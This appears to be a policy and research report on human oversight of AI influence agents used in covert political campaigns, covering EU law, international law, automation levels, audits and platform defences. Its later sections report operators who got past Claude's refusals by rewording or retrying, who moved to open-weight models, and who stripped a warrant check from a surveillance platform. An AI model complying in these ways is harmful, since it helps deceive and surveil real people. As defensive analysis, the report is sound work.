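
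Besides its bans, the EU AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include those intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, the person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

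This duty still only requires that people be able to intervene, so a campaign could comply without anyone approving any recipient. When a high-risk system identifies a person remotely from their face or another physical trait, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The drafters did not include a similar requirement for political messages.

The entry on voting leaves out systems whose output the public does not encounter directly, such as tools that organise or optimise a campaign's administration or logistics. An agent that chats with the ferry worker is clearly covered, but a separate program that only ranks residents might not be, because they never see the ranking. Its maker would call it logistics, while a regulator could reply that choosing whom to influence is a political decision. If the regulator is right, the program also could not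 use the act's exemption for minor tasks, which excludes systems that profile people.

These oversight duties will not apply until 2 December 2027 because an amendment postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The act also excludes any system used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. If a political party's consultant and a defence ministry ran identical software, the ministry solely for defence, the act would cover only the consultant.

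Under the act's transparency rules, people who interact directly with an AI system should learn that it is one, which would end most conversations run by a false persona. Publishers must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, but human review exempts them if someone takes editorial responsibility for the text.

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, does not require a human decision. It restricts the data advertisers can use to choose recipients online. The data must come from the person concerned, who must have explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. The regulation bans profiling with sensitive data, such as political opinions or ethnicity, even with consent. In the three months before an election or referendum, advertising firms may not work for most sponsors from outside the EU.

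If the port town were in the EU, these rules would prohibit nearly every step that led to the ferry worker, from collecting their forum posts to guessing their politics. The definition of political advertising includes messages that an organisation produces in-house to influence a local referendum. Unlike a reviewer's attention, a limit on data also doesn't weaken over a shift. But the rules work mainly through companies that sell advertising openly, and a network of fake accounts can send private messages without buying anything. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU when the regulation took effect, which closed that channel to honest campaigners too.

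### What international law prohibits

Three bodies of international law deal with influence on people in another country, and none requires a human to choose the recipient. They govern the state's conduct, and a government whose armed forces run an agent is responsible for the agent's messages whether or not an officer read them.

The principle of non-intervention forbids a state to coerce another in matters that the other is entitled to decide freely, such as its political system. The International Court of Justice called coercion the essence of the offence in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). Persuasion is normally lawful, even when it is unwelcome. States disagree about when deception becomes coercion:

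- The US State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, argued in 2016 that interfering with a country's ability to hold an election, or manipulating the results, would be a clear violation.
- New Zealand's 2020 statement adds a long, coordinated disinformation campaign that significantly undermines a country's public health efforts in a pandemic.
- Germany's 2021 position paper includes disinformation that deliberately incites riots or civil strife and so seriously disrupts an election.

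New Zealand published its view in December 2020, while the American campaign against Sinovac was running. Under that view, the campaign could have been unlawful if it significantly damaged the Philippine vaccination programme, which is difficult to prove. The harbour campaign is unlike these examples. It tries to change how people vote but does not interfere with the voting or the count, so many governments would probably call it hostile but not illegal.

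Human rights law protects the person who receives the message, rather than the state. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to hold opinions without interference, and the UN committee that monitors it wrote in 1996 that voters should be free from "manipulative interference of any kind". On a plain reading, that covers an agent that poses as a neighbour and uses a secret profile of the recipient. But it is disputed whether a government owes this duty to people abroad. The United States has long maintained that the covenant protects only people on a state's own territory. The committee extends it to anyone within a state's power or effective control, but a person who receives a message from abroad may not meet that test either.

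The law of armed conflict permits a good deal of deception. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, lists misinformation among the lawful ruses of war. It also prohibits threats of violence whose main purpose is to terrorise civilians. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, an occupying power may not use propaganda to get the people under its control to enlist in its forces. There is little agreement about what lies between these limits. The protocol requires "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations, but lawyers dispute whether sending messages counts as such an operation when nobody is physically harmed.

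Countries may reach a new agreement on human control of AI, but it would probably address a danger other than influence agents. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham's main warning was about AI that improves itself without human direction. An influence agent that does what its sponsor wants is still under human control in that sense. A government could therefore sign the compact and still let software choose whom to deceive, unless the compact specifies which decisions a person must make.

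## Which forms of human control are meaningful

An agreement that listed the decisions a person must make would also need a standard for how the person makes them. Someone who clicks "approve" on 960 messages in a day has formally made 960 decisions. Engineers, arms-control campaigners and philosophers have tried to define a higher standard than formal approval, mostly for vehicles and weapons.

### Levels of automation

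*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers could share control of remotely operated underwater vehicles, and set out the best-known scale of automation, which has ten levels. At level 5, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person stops it in time. At level 7, it acts and then informs the person, and by level 10 it decides both whether to act and whether to tell anyone. These levels correspond roughly to a human in, on and out of the loop.

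A single number can't describe a campaign in which people control some decisions and software controls others. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. These stages help show who controls the selection of individuals. An officer who picks every name from a ranked list controls the choice, but the software that gathered and analysed the data has already determined which names the officer considers.

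*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and the agent helps on request. The agent contacts an approver only when it gets stuck or needs permission for a consequential action. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same levels to grade the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, with stricter controls at higher levels.

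Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability, so a very capable agent can still wait for permission. A sponsor who removes human approval has therefore made a choice, even if the sponsor attributes it to better technology.

The levels are less useful for judging whether the user's involvement changes anything. Feng and colleagues warn that approvers may start rubber-stamping, and that an agent that needs only a simple approval to finish a task poses similar risks to one that needs none. They also allow the user to be another AI. In the harbour campaign, the coordinating model assigns tasks to the persona agents, which makes it their user. An agent that waits for that model's permission would be at the approver level even though no person had seen the message.

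### The origin of "meaningful human control"

The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The British government had promised that weapons would always operate under human control, but a 2011 military doctrine note described letting a drone fire on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and potentially legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, pointed out that a person always sets some parameters of a mission, so a promise of "human control" might rule out very little. The group called instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with at least three requirements:

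- Information: the operator and planners know the context, the likely effects and why the system suggested each target.
- Action: a person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- Accountability: those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

Article 36 (2015) added that control must amount to more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". As the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" spread, many people dropped the last three words. UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, urged them to specify whether they meant control over a weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. Anyone who promises human control over influence agents should be equally specific about what humans will control.

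Article 36 accepts that one attack can include several targets. In its view, control stops being meaningful when a system carries out several attacks that each require someone to consider the target, context and effects. By analogy, sending one notice to 5,000 subscribers could count as a single action, but holding private conversations with 5,000 people, each based on a different profile, could not.

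### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that having a person "in the loop" isn't enough for meaningful control, because that person may lack the information or options to affect what matters. They propose two necessary conditions.

The first is *tracking*. A system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that its behaviour would change if the reasons or facts did. Good results don't prove that a system does this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background of the wolf photographs. The harbour agent could make a similar mistake. If people who complain about noise tend to post at night, software looking for them might learn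 to select anyone who posts at night, including harbour workers on the night shift.

The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold them responsible. Suppose the harbour campaign's engineer knows that only 15% of the people on the list belong there, but thinks targeting is the official's responsibility. The official accepts responsibility but believes the list is accurate. Neither meets the condition, because each understands only one of the two things it requires.

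Neither condition requires a person to make each decision as it arises. The relevant reasons may be a designer's or legislator's, so whether control is meaningful depends largely on whose reasons the system should track. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a system may perfectly track "proximal" reasons, such as an operator's immediate instruction, but fail to track more distant ones. The agent that drifted towards bereaved people followed the instruction to get replies, but not any wish its sponsor may have had to leave such people alone.

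That paper also discusses a stricter view, which requires a system to respond to the reasons that ought to count, not just the reasons its principal acts on. On this view, a sponsor who doesn't mind exploiting grief would lack meaningful control of an agent that does exactly what the sponsor wants. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. Their example is a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the law. Their less strict view is more useful for describing influence operations, because it separates who controlled a campaign from whether the campaign was right. It also means the group whose committee approved material written in an Iranian activist's name may have had meaningful control of its agent.

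### What an effective overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that oversight is meant to reduce risk. They conclude that overseers are effective only if they can change what happens, know enough about the situation, control their own actions, and have the right intentions for the role.

Each condition can fail in a messaging campaign. A reviewer may be able to reject drafts to the ferry worker but not take the ferry worker off the list, so the system writes a new draft after each rejection. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options". Self-control can fail when the work is so dull that a normal person's attention wanders. Intentions are a particular problem in covert campaigns, because a reviewer who works for the sponsor may be trying to reduce the risk of exposure without considering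 the risk to the recipient.

An overseer who meets the conditions at first may later stop meeting them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that long use of automated systems weakens the skills needed to supervise them. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an "irony of automation", in which operators become less prepared to step in as the system does more by itself. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue, and interrupting routine approvals at points that need thought. A campaign that replaces its writers with reviewers may find after a year that the reviewers no longer know the town well enough to judge a message.

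### Six places to put a person

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, notes that a person can set a goal, approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch a stream of actions or investigate afterwards, and that each of these positions comes with different information, delays and work.

The table compares six placements of human control in a campaign that sends 5,000 people a first message and four replies each, 25,000 messages in total. The hours are illustrative and assume that it takes ten minutes to check a person's profile properly and that there is a new selection rule every week for four weeks.

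| What the person does | Decisions governed | What the person must see | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each message | Message and live reply; also timing and account if the draft shows them | The text, the recipient's profile and earlier messages to that recipient | 208 at 30 seconds each; 4,167 at ten minutes each |
| Approves each individual | Individuals selected | The profile and its sources, the reason for selection, and what contact could cost the person | 833 |
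| Approves each selection rule | Population searched; individuals selected, but only indirectly; revisions that change the rule | The criteria, threshold and exclusions, and a sample of the people selected | 16, at four hours a rule |
| Approves each campaign | Goal; usually the population searched | The aim, audience, named sponsor, and limits on what the agent may change | 8 |
| Supervises live and can stop the agent | Live reply; further messages of any kind | Conversations as they happen, with enough background to follow them | 125, if one person watches ten 15-minute conversations at once |
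| Audits afterwards | None already taken; can inform the revision of the plan | A random sample with profiles, and totals by type of recipient | 50, for 300 messages at ten minutes each |

No single placement of human control covers all seven decisions. Message approval covers the most text, but it takes the most work and is the most vulnerable to reviewer fatigue. Giving reviewers more options may help a little. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a feature of Amazon's agent software that lets a person change an action's details or add context before it goes ahead, rather than only accept or reject it. A reviewer with that option could replace a false claim, but would still see one message at a time.

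A reviewer who approves each individual can consider whether the campaign should contact that person at all. But the reviewer relies on a file that may describe the wrong person or leave out a recent death. The Singapore document cites Google DeepMind research that anticipates attacks in which harmless-looking summaries exploit reviewers' tendency to trust a machine. Approving a person also doesn't limit what the agent later writes to them.

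Approving a selection rule takes little effort, and the rule then determines thousands of contacts. This control fails when nobody can predict whom the rule will pick, as with the rule that wrongly classifies night-shift workers as people bothered by noise. Checking a sample of the selected people before approving the rule would often reveal the problem. The approval also has to lapse when the software changes the rule. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" that would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, and these would similarly need renewal if the agent's tools or surroundings changed.

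A person who approves only the campaign can reject its purpose, which reviewers at lower levels usually can't. But that person can't catch errors in the details. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. An official who reads a sensible plan for the harbour campaign could make the same assumption.

Live supervision fails when agents work faster than people can follow. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before anything visibly goes wrong. Supervisors also need a way to pause a single conversation, because they will hesitate to shut down all 1,000 accounts over one worrying exchange. Both controls prevent only further messages, not those already sent.

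### What an audit can find

If a share *p* of messages break the rules, and auditors check a random sample of *n* messages, the probability that the sample contains at least one violation is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of messages contain a violation, auditors who check a sample of 300 have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, and would expect to find three. For a rarer problem, affecting one message in 1,000, they would need a sample of about 3,000 to have the same chance.

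These figures assume that auditors recognise every violation they read. If they recognise only 70%, the chance of detecting at least one in a sample of 300 falls to about 88%. Even when auditors make no mistakes, a clean sample does not rule out many violations. In a campaign of 25,000 messages, a 1% violation rate means 250 forbidden messages, and about one audit in 20 would find none of them.

Auditors who read scattered messages also can't see how a conversation developed. They could instead read 60 whole conversations of five messages each with about the same effort. But if all 250 violations were in 50 of the 5,000 conversations, they would have only a 45% chance of reading at least one of those 50. Reading whole conversations is better for understanding how an agent treats people, but worse than checking single messages for finding isolated violations.

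An audit is especially good at revealing patterns. If 93% of messages went to bereaved people, so would about 279 of the 300 sampled messages, and an auditor who read the recipients' profiles would almost certainly notice.

Auditors find problems only after people have received the messages, but a sponsor can limit the damage by sending a small batch first. Suppose the harbour campaign sent 1,000 messages on the first day and ten of them broke the rules. Seven auditors could check 300 of the messages in a day, with about a 97% chance that the sample included at least one of the ten. If the auditors found one, the sponsor could hold back the other 24,000 messages.

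Whether an audit leads to accountability depends on who can use the results. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that technical controls don't provide accountability unless users, auditors, operators and affected outsiders can connect them to authority, evidence and a remedy. An audit that only the sponsor reads might improve the next campaign without helping the people already messaged.

### An open campaign and a covert approach

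Suppose the port's operator campaigns openly for the harbour expansion. Its agent writes to 5,000 residents who signed up for updates and agreed to this use of their data. Each message names the company and states that an AI wrote it. This would probably be lawful in most places if the company followed local rules on political advertising.

Approving the campaign and its selection rules, with an early audit, would take about 74 hours. Approving every resident would take 833 hours and add little, because the residents can do much of the checking themselves. They know who is writing and can correct a wrong assumption, leave the list or complain to a regulator. The main risk is in the replies. The agent could promise a resident noise compensation that the company does not plan to pay, and approving the campaign and its selection rules would not prevent this. The company should limit what the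 agent may promise and have someone available to take over difficult conversations.

The Digital Case Officer proposal includes a fictional approach to a foreign researcher that requires much stricter control. The software selects the researcher, codenamed ALMOND, because of anonymous posts that question research ethics, travel near places where spies are known to meet, and signs of frustration and social withdrawal. ALMOND may be ready to help a foreign service, or may be ill or grieving. An officer who had only approved a rule to look for frustrated researchers wouldn't know which.

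The officer therefore needs to approve ALMOND individually, after seeing the evidence behind the score and considering what harm contact could do. The officer could also read every message. If the software exchanges 20 messages with ALMOND during the week, checking each for ten minutes would take three hours and 20 minutes. The argument that close review takes too much staff time depends on there being many people to review, and here there is only one.

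SCSP lists "the final selection of an individual for targeting" among the decisions that a human must be responsible for. But its proposed safeguards would let the AI engage potential sources by itself and require sign-off before it formally recruits them. The first message may already have put ALMOND, the researcher, in danger if their government is watching. The survey of AI agents describes the general problem that an agent that asks only after an irreversible action has notified the person without giving them a chance to control it.

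Live supervision could stop the conversation from getting worse, but couldn't withdraw the opening message. SCSP would also log every message so that an oversight officer could ask why the AI targeted someone and get an answer based on specific data. That would help protect the next person selected, though ALMOND would never learn that the log existed.

The cost argument applies again if the service uses AI to manage hundreds of these conversations at once, as SCSP suggests it could. Reviewing 20 messages to each of 300 people, at ten minutes a message, would take 1,000 hours. To keep the same standard of review, the service would have to hire more officers or approach fewer people.

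### Whether every individual needs approval

One position is that a person must approve each individual the agent selects, because each individual bears the harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report a similar position in the weapons debate, where the philosopher Peter Asaro insists that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to start every attack. The argument is persuasive for covert influence because a message that most people on a list can safely ignore can still harm the one person it puts under suspicion.

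Opponents can answer that requiring someone to approve each of 5,000 people would lead to hurried clicks, which would be recorded as human judgement even though nobody had exercised any. They can add that some harms, such as a changed referendum result, are collective and wouldn't be visible in any single approval.

The second point shows that individual approval isn't sufficient, but it could still be necessary. Treating approval as a limit on volume can answer the first point. Three reviewers who spend ten minutes on each person can approve 144 people in an eight-hour day, so a campaign aimed at 5,000 would take them 35 working days. A sponsor who found this too slow could contact fewer people. The limit makes sense when a wrong approach could seriously harm someone, as with informants, people in debt or dissidents with arrest records. It would be excessive for updates that people have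 asked to receive.

### Whether control of rules is enough

Advertisers approve an audience and a budget, and nobody expects them to approve each viewer. By analogy, a sponsor who controls the campaign and its selection rules might need no further control. The legal scholar Mark Roorda similarly argues that commanders keep sufficient control over autonomous weapons if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before deploying them.

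Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can be in control without being present at the final step. But they doubt that procedures alone are enough, because commanders may not understand the machine. A commander would have to assess many things, including how accurate it is, whether it can comply with the law, how likely the enemy is to tamper with it and how well its operators are trained. Officials who approve an influence agent's selection rule have a similar problem if they can't predict whom the agent will choose.

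The advertising comparison also leaves out why people tolerate ordinary advertisements: viewers can usually recognise them, and they don't pose as messages from a neighbour or reply when viewers confide in them. Control of rules is probably enough for the port company's open campaign, where the sponsor has named itself and residents can object. In a covert campaign, recipients don't know who the sponsor is and can't object to it, so someone on the sponsor's side has to consider them individually.

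Designers can also make rules safer by removing hard cases in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, designers can restrict an influence agent to a fixed list of adults who have agreed to receive messages, and prevent the agent from adding names.

### Whether rivals leave time for approval

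SCSP warns that American intelligence agencies risk being outmatched by adversaries who are eagerly adopting AI. Yayboke argues that the United States underuses AI for offensive information operations, and that it "does not have to play fair" against foreign targets. The case is strongest when a false rumour spreads on polling day, because if an official has to approve every correction, most of the audience may have voted before they see one.

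But officials can approve the facts, sources and limits for such corrections beforehand, and let software answer openly within them. Speed is a much weaker reason to let software choose whom to deceive. In SCSP's own example, the software spends about a week talking to ALMOND, so taking an extra hour to check the profile would make little difference.

It is also unclear how much speed rivals have gained by removing people, since Schroeder and colleagues found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms at scale. Most known campaigns have attracted little genuine response, so a government might gain little by matching their volume. That could change if agents become much more persuasive in private conversations, which outsiders can hardly observe.

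Even SCSP and Yayboke would keep people involved in these operations. The argument from speed is strongest for live replies, but a sponsor can approve the recipient in advance and supervise the conversation live.

### Whether approval can excuse manipulation

The last position is that covertly manipulating people wrongs them, no matter who approves it. SCSP comes close to this when it writes that human sources are not "mere instruments". It worries that an AI might pretend to love someone, and says ethical services generally make sure recruits understand the risks they are taking.

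The theory behind tracking and tracing also supports this position. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted these two conditions from work by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza on when people are responsible for their actions. In that work, people who act because of psychological manipulation or subliminal persuasion lack the control responsibility requires. A sponsor could therefore have meaningful control of an agent while using it to reduce the recipient's control over their own choices. An honest argument that happens to suit the ferry worker wouldn't reduce the worker's control, but exploiting the worker's grief might.

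Defenders of covert operations can reply that deception is sometimes justified. Many people would accept an undercover officer posing as a sympathiser to talk someone out of a bombing, even though the target never agreed to be deceived. If such exceptions exist, somebody has to judge whether a case qualifies, which requires evidence about the particular person. Human approval also matters when an operation is wrong, because a reviewer who removes children and bereaved people from the target list prevents some of the harm.

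The reply refutes the claim that human control makes no moral difference. It doesn't show that approval can replace the recipient's consent, or that an ordinary political dispute is comparable to preventing a bombing. The people who approved the American campaign against a Chinese vaccine understood its purpose, but their approval didn't help the Filipinos the campaign misled. In the harbour campaign, a careful reviewer could make sure that the ferry worker's profile was accurate and the message polite, but the message would still come from an invented neighbour.

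## What outsiders can do when the operator wants no oversight

A rule that a person must approve each recipient works only if the operator follows it. A government that wants to deceive the residents of a foreign port town can ignore the rule or hire a reviewer who approves everything. Then only outsiders can protect the ferry worker, and each of them sees just part of the campaign.

| Who can intervene | What they can see | When | What they can do |
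|---|---|---|---|
| The company that provides the AI model | Requests to plan the campaign, profile people and write messages | Mostly before launch | Refuse requests, ban accounts, tip off others |
| The platform that carries the messages | Accounts, their behaviour and their public posts | Once the accounts exist | Remove accounts, warn users |
| Researchers and journalists | Public posts, leaked files and any data that companies share | Usually after launch | Expose the campaign, tip off companies |
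| The person approached | The messages they receive | During the conversation | Ignore, question or report the sender |

### Refusals and bans by model providers

Operators ask AI models to plan campaigns, choose targets and write material, so a model's provider can often see an operation while it is being prepared. Anthropic looks for signs of this work in how people use Claude, bans the accounts involved and, where appropriate, shares what it learns with other companies and the authorities. A ban at this stage can stop an operation before it messages anyone.

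Refusals achieved less. In several of Anthropic's cases, Claude turned down a request and the operation continued in another way.

| Operation | What Claude refused | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | To name real people as militants, which was meant to make security forces act against them | The operator attributed claims to anonymous sources instead |
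| Malaysian election platform | Work on a dossier that Claude had identified as political defamation | The operator negotiated milder wording and kept building |
| User linked to a Chinese police academy | A weekly report on suppressing unrest | The user tried again and got guidance naming ten people for "control" |
| Recruitment of informants in Syria | Covert interrogation and large numbers of fake personas | Claude still profiled candidates, drafted scripts and translated replies |
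| Iranian surveillance units | Explicit requests for profiling and propaganda | Claude still wrote many of the surveillance tools |

Anthropic admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in the cases linked to Chinese police and state security. In one case, Claude complied across many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

An operator who can keep trying needs only one success. In a separate case involving malware aimed at people in Iran, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an operator who made ten attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Claude's safeguards were also less consistent when a request revealed less of the plan. Profiling requests often reveal little, because asking a model to summarise the ferry worker's posts looks much like market research.

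These cases can't show how often the safeguards work. Anthropic picked them because they were notable and new, not because they were typical.

OpenAI also bans accounts, publishes its findings and tips off others. Its June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that the company had banned. One group generated comments and images claiming that data centres were raising families' electricity bills.

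In the Russian operation "Dark Clark", OpenAI saw a different part of the work than Anthropic usually sees. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material. A provider can therefore learn about a live campaign if the operators use its model to write reports about it, although they may exaggerate in those reports.

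The ban may have done little damage to Dark Clark's supposed research centre. Employees in Latin America appear to have produced much of its published research themselves, without knowing that they worked for a Russian operation (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

An operator banned by one company can also move to another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an influence operation that Anthropic exposed that year to a group OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Other operators return to the same company. The Bangladeshi fake-news operator had already used 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects attempts to open more.

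Companies can make these operations harder to run by sharing what they find. Information from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation and Meta to the fake "International Burke Institute". OpenAI banned Russian accounts that promoted the institute (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). Some researchers say the institute falsely claimed a connection with them.

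### Open-weight models and the Malian platform

A provider can refuse requests and ban accounts only while the model runs on the provider's own servers. When an operator runs a downloaded open-weight model, its developer can't see the requests and has no account to ban. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but the operator can retrain it, and the refusal training may have little effect anyway. The small models in Olejnik's persona test, for instance, never refused. The agents in the New York Times investigation also ran on open-weight models.

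Anthropic ran into this limit in Mali. A consultant, probably based in Bamako and working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance platform called "Lakana 360". It monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards, and a language model writes an intelligence file on any phone number an officer enters.

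Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records. The operator had the warrant requirement removed from the part of the platform that writes the files. The control was off by default, and the platform could keep the data indefinitely.

Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which ended Claude's part in the design work. The ban did not affect the platform, which ran on local models on the customer's premises.

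Lakana 360 is for surveillance, but an influence campaign could divide its work in the same way, using a hosted model to build the software and a local one to choose recipients and write to them. If the harbour campaign's software required a person to approve each resident, the sponsor's engineer could remove that requirement, so it would be no safer than the warrant requirement.

Anthropic learned about the platform only because the consultant used Claude to build it. Once local models can do that engineering well enough, a provider may not see such a project at any stage.

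### Detection by platforms

An agent usually needs accounts to reach people, whatever model it runs on. Meta argues that this still gives defenders an advantage. It found the networks in its August 2026 report through the accounts' behaviour, technical traces and connections to each other, which are hard to disguise completely, even with AI.

Meta typically blocks advertisements from "Doppelganger", a long-running Russian campaign, before anyone sees them. It also found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to use or sell once they were older. A dormant account has no text to check, but the way its owner created it can still look suspicious.

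But Meta's findings cover only the networks it could detect. Meta also has a commercial interest in persuading users, advertisers and regulators that its defences work. Detection may also come late. One network run from France and Spain, probably on behalf of Russians, had spent about $21,400 on advertisements by the time Meta removed it, and about 184,200 accounts followed its Facebook pages.

Meta acknowledges that removals rarely end a threat for good. After years of enforcement, the groups behind Doppelganger have added several smaller campaigns with different tactics. Meta says defenders have a real advantage over AI-enabled operations, but that it is "likely not indefinite".

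Schroeder and colleagues give a reason to expect that advantage to shrink. Detectors generally look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent, so a swarm whose accounts differ in voice and timing is harder to detect. Those accounts can also stay in a community for a long time and gradually shift its discussions.

This forecast doesn't come from a test on a real platform, and it doesn't contradict Meta's description of the networks it has caught. The Pakistani accounts suggest that waiting doesn't protect an operator who creates accounts in bulk. A smaller, more varied set might be much harder to find, but neither source measures the difference.

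More sensitive detectors would also flag more real people. Residents who organise a protest against the harbour expansion may all post on the same evening and repeat the same arguments. A platform that mistook them for a swarm would silence real opposition.

Schroeder and colleagues doubt that platforms will voluntarily look hard enough for fake accounts, because these accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. They propose compulsory monitoring with public audits, and would bar non-compliant platforms from app stores or advertising markets. They also warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively.

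### Private messages

Most evidence from platforms concerns networks that post in public. An agent that writes to one person produces no burst of similar posts, and encryption may hide its words. Meta can't read personal messages on WhatsApp or Messenger unless a user shares them. When someone reports a sender on WhatsApp, the company receives up to the sender's last five messages.

If the harbour campaign ran on WhatsApp and sent each resident a first message and four replies, one report would show Meta every message the sponsor had sent that resident. But Meta would depend on residents to report the messages. Suppose 1,000 accounts share 5,000 residents equally, and one resident in 1,000 reports the sender. Meta would receive five reports, almost certainly about five different accounts, and each could look like an isolated complaint.

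People who believe the deception, as the Iranian activist's contacts apparently did, have no reason to report it. Anthropic found both the operation that cloned his account and the search for informants in Syria because the operators used Claude. If they had used local models, both might still be unknown.

Platforms can sometimes find people being approached in private messages by investigating a wider network. While investigating a terrorist group on the border of Pakistan and Afghanistan, Meta identified accounts that seemed to be recruiting young people through Messenger. If an account approached one person and had no visible links to other accounts, investigators would have far fewer leads.

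### Warning the people targeted

A warning can help someone even when nobody can stop the sender. In a spyware case described by Meta, WhatsApp identified about 200 people, mostly in Italy, who may have downloaded a fake version of the app from a surveillance company. WhatsApp logged them out, told them about the danger and encouraged them to remove the fake app. Meta does not report how many people did so.

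Anthropic does not mention warning the people profiled in its influence and surveillance cases, such as the 18 members of the European Parliament. It may have left this to the authorities and companies it shared information with. Warning people directly can also be risky, because police in a country such as Iran might find the warning.

Meta's largest warning campaigns concern terrorist recruitment. The company sent messages to about 130,000 younger users in Pakistan, 20,000 in Colombia and 8,000 mainly in Germany, most of whom were connected to accounts it had removed. The messages explained why people had received them and linked to educational material.

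Meta reports a "robust causal effect on account deactivation" in Colombia but gives no figures. It also does not explain whether more people closed their own accounts or Meta had to close fewer. Neither result would directly show that anyone had resisted recruitment.

Meta also had to choose whom to send these warnings to. In Colombia, it used AI image analysis to find users who might be vulnerable. In Pakistan, it set its threshold to include people with only slight connections to the removed accounts, so many recipients were probably never at risk. But Meta wrote openly and gave its reasons, so someone chosen by mistake could see why they had received the message and ignore it.

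### Disclosing that the sender is a machine

The ferry worker would stop believing in the invented neighbour after learning that an AI was writing the messages. A deceptive operator won't disclose this, but a platform might be able to. Schroeder and colleagues suggest optional "AI shields" that would label posts likely to come from a swarm and let users hide them. They warn that swarms could use false reports to get their opponents labelled instead.

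An AI label might not make an argument less persuasive. People in the experiment by Velez and colleagues knew they were using a chatbot, and its open arguments still had a large effect. The experiment had no group that believed the chatbot was a person, so it didn't test whether disclosure reduced the effect. Disclosure may matter more in fraud and recruitment, where success depends on who the sender appears to be.

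### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood checks that a real person is behind an account, ideally without revealing who it is. Schroeder and colleagues think stronger evidence of who is behind an account is one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation more expensive. They also note that millions of people online have no identity documents, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that operators can hijack verified accounts. A requirement to use real names could endanger dissidents and whistleblowers.

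They therefore suggest letting verified people post anonymously, repeating the verification from time to time, and charging a symbolic subscription fee. They don't report any trials of these measures. At $1 a month per account, a campaign with 1,000 accounts would pay $1,000 a month. That might deter a lone propagandist, but probably not a sponsor who can spend $21,400 on advertisements.

Proof of personhood also can't show who writes the messages or who pays for them. Dark Clark's employees in Latin America were real people and could have passed the check honestly. Someone else could pass it and then let an agent write from the account.

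### Giving researchers access to data

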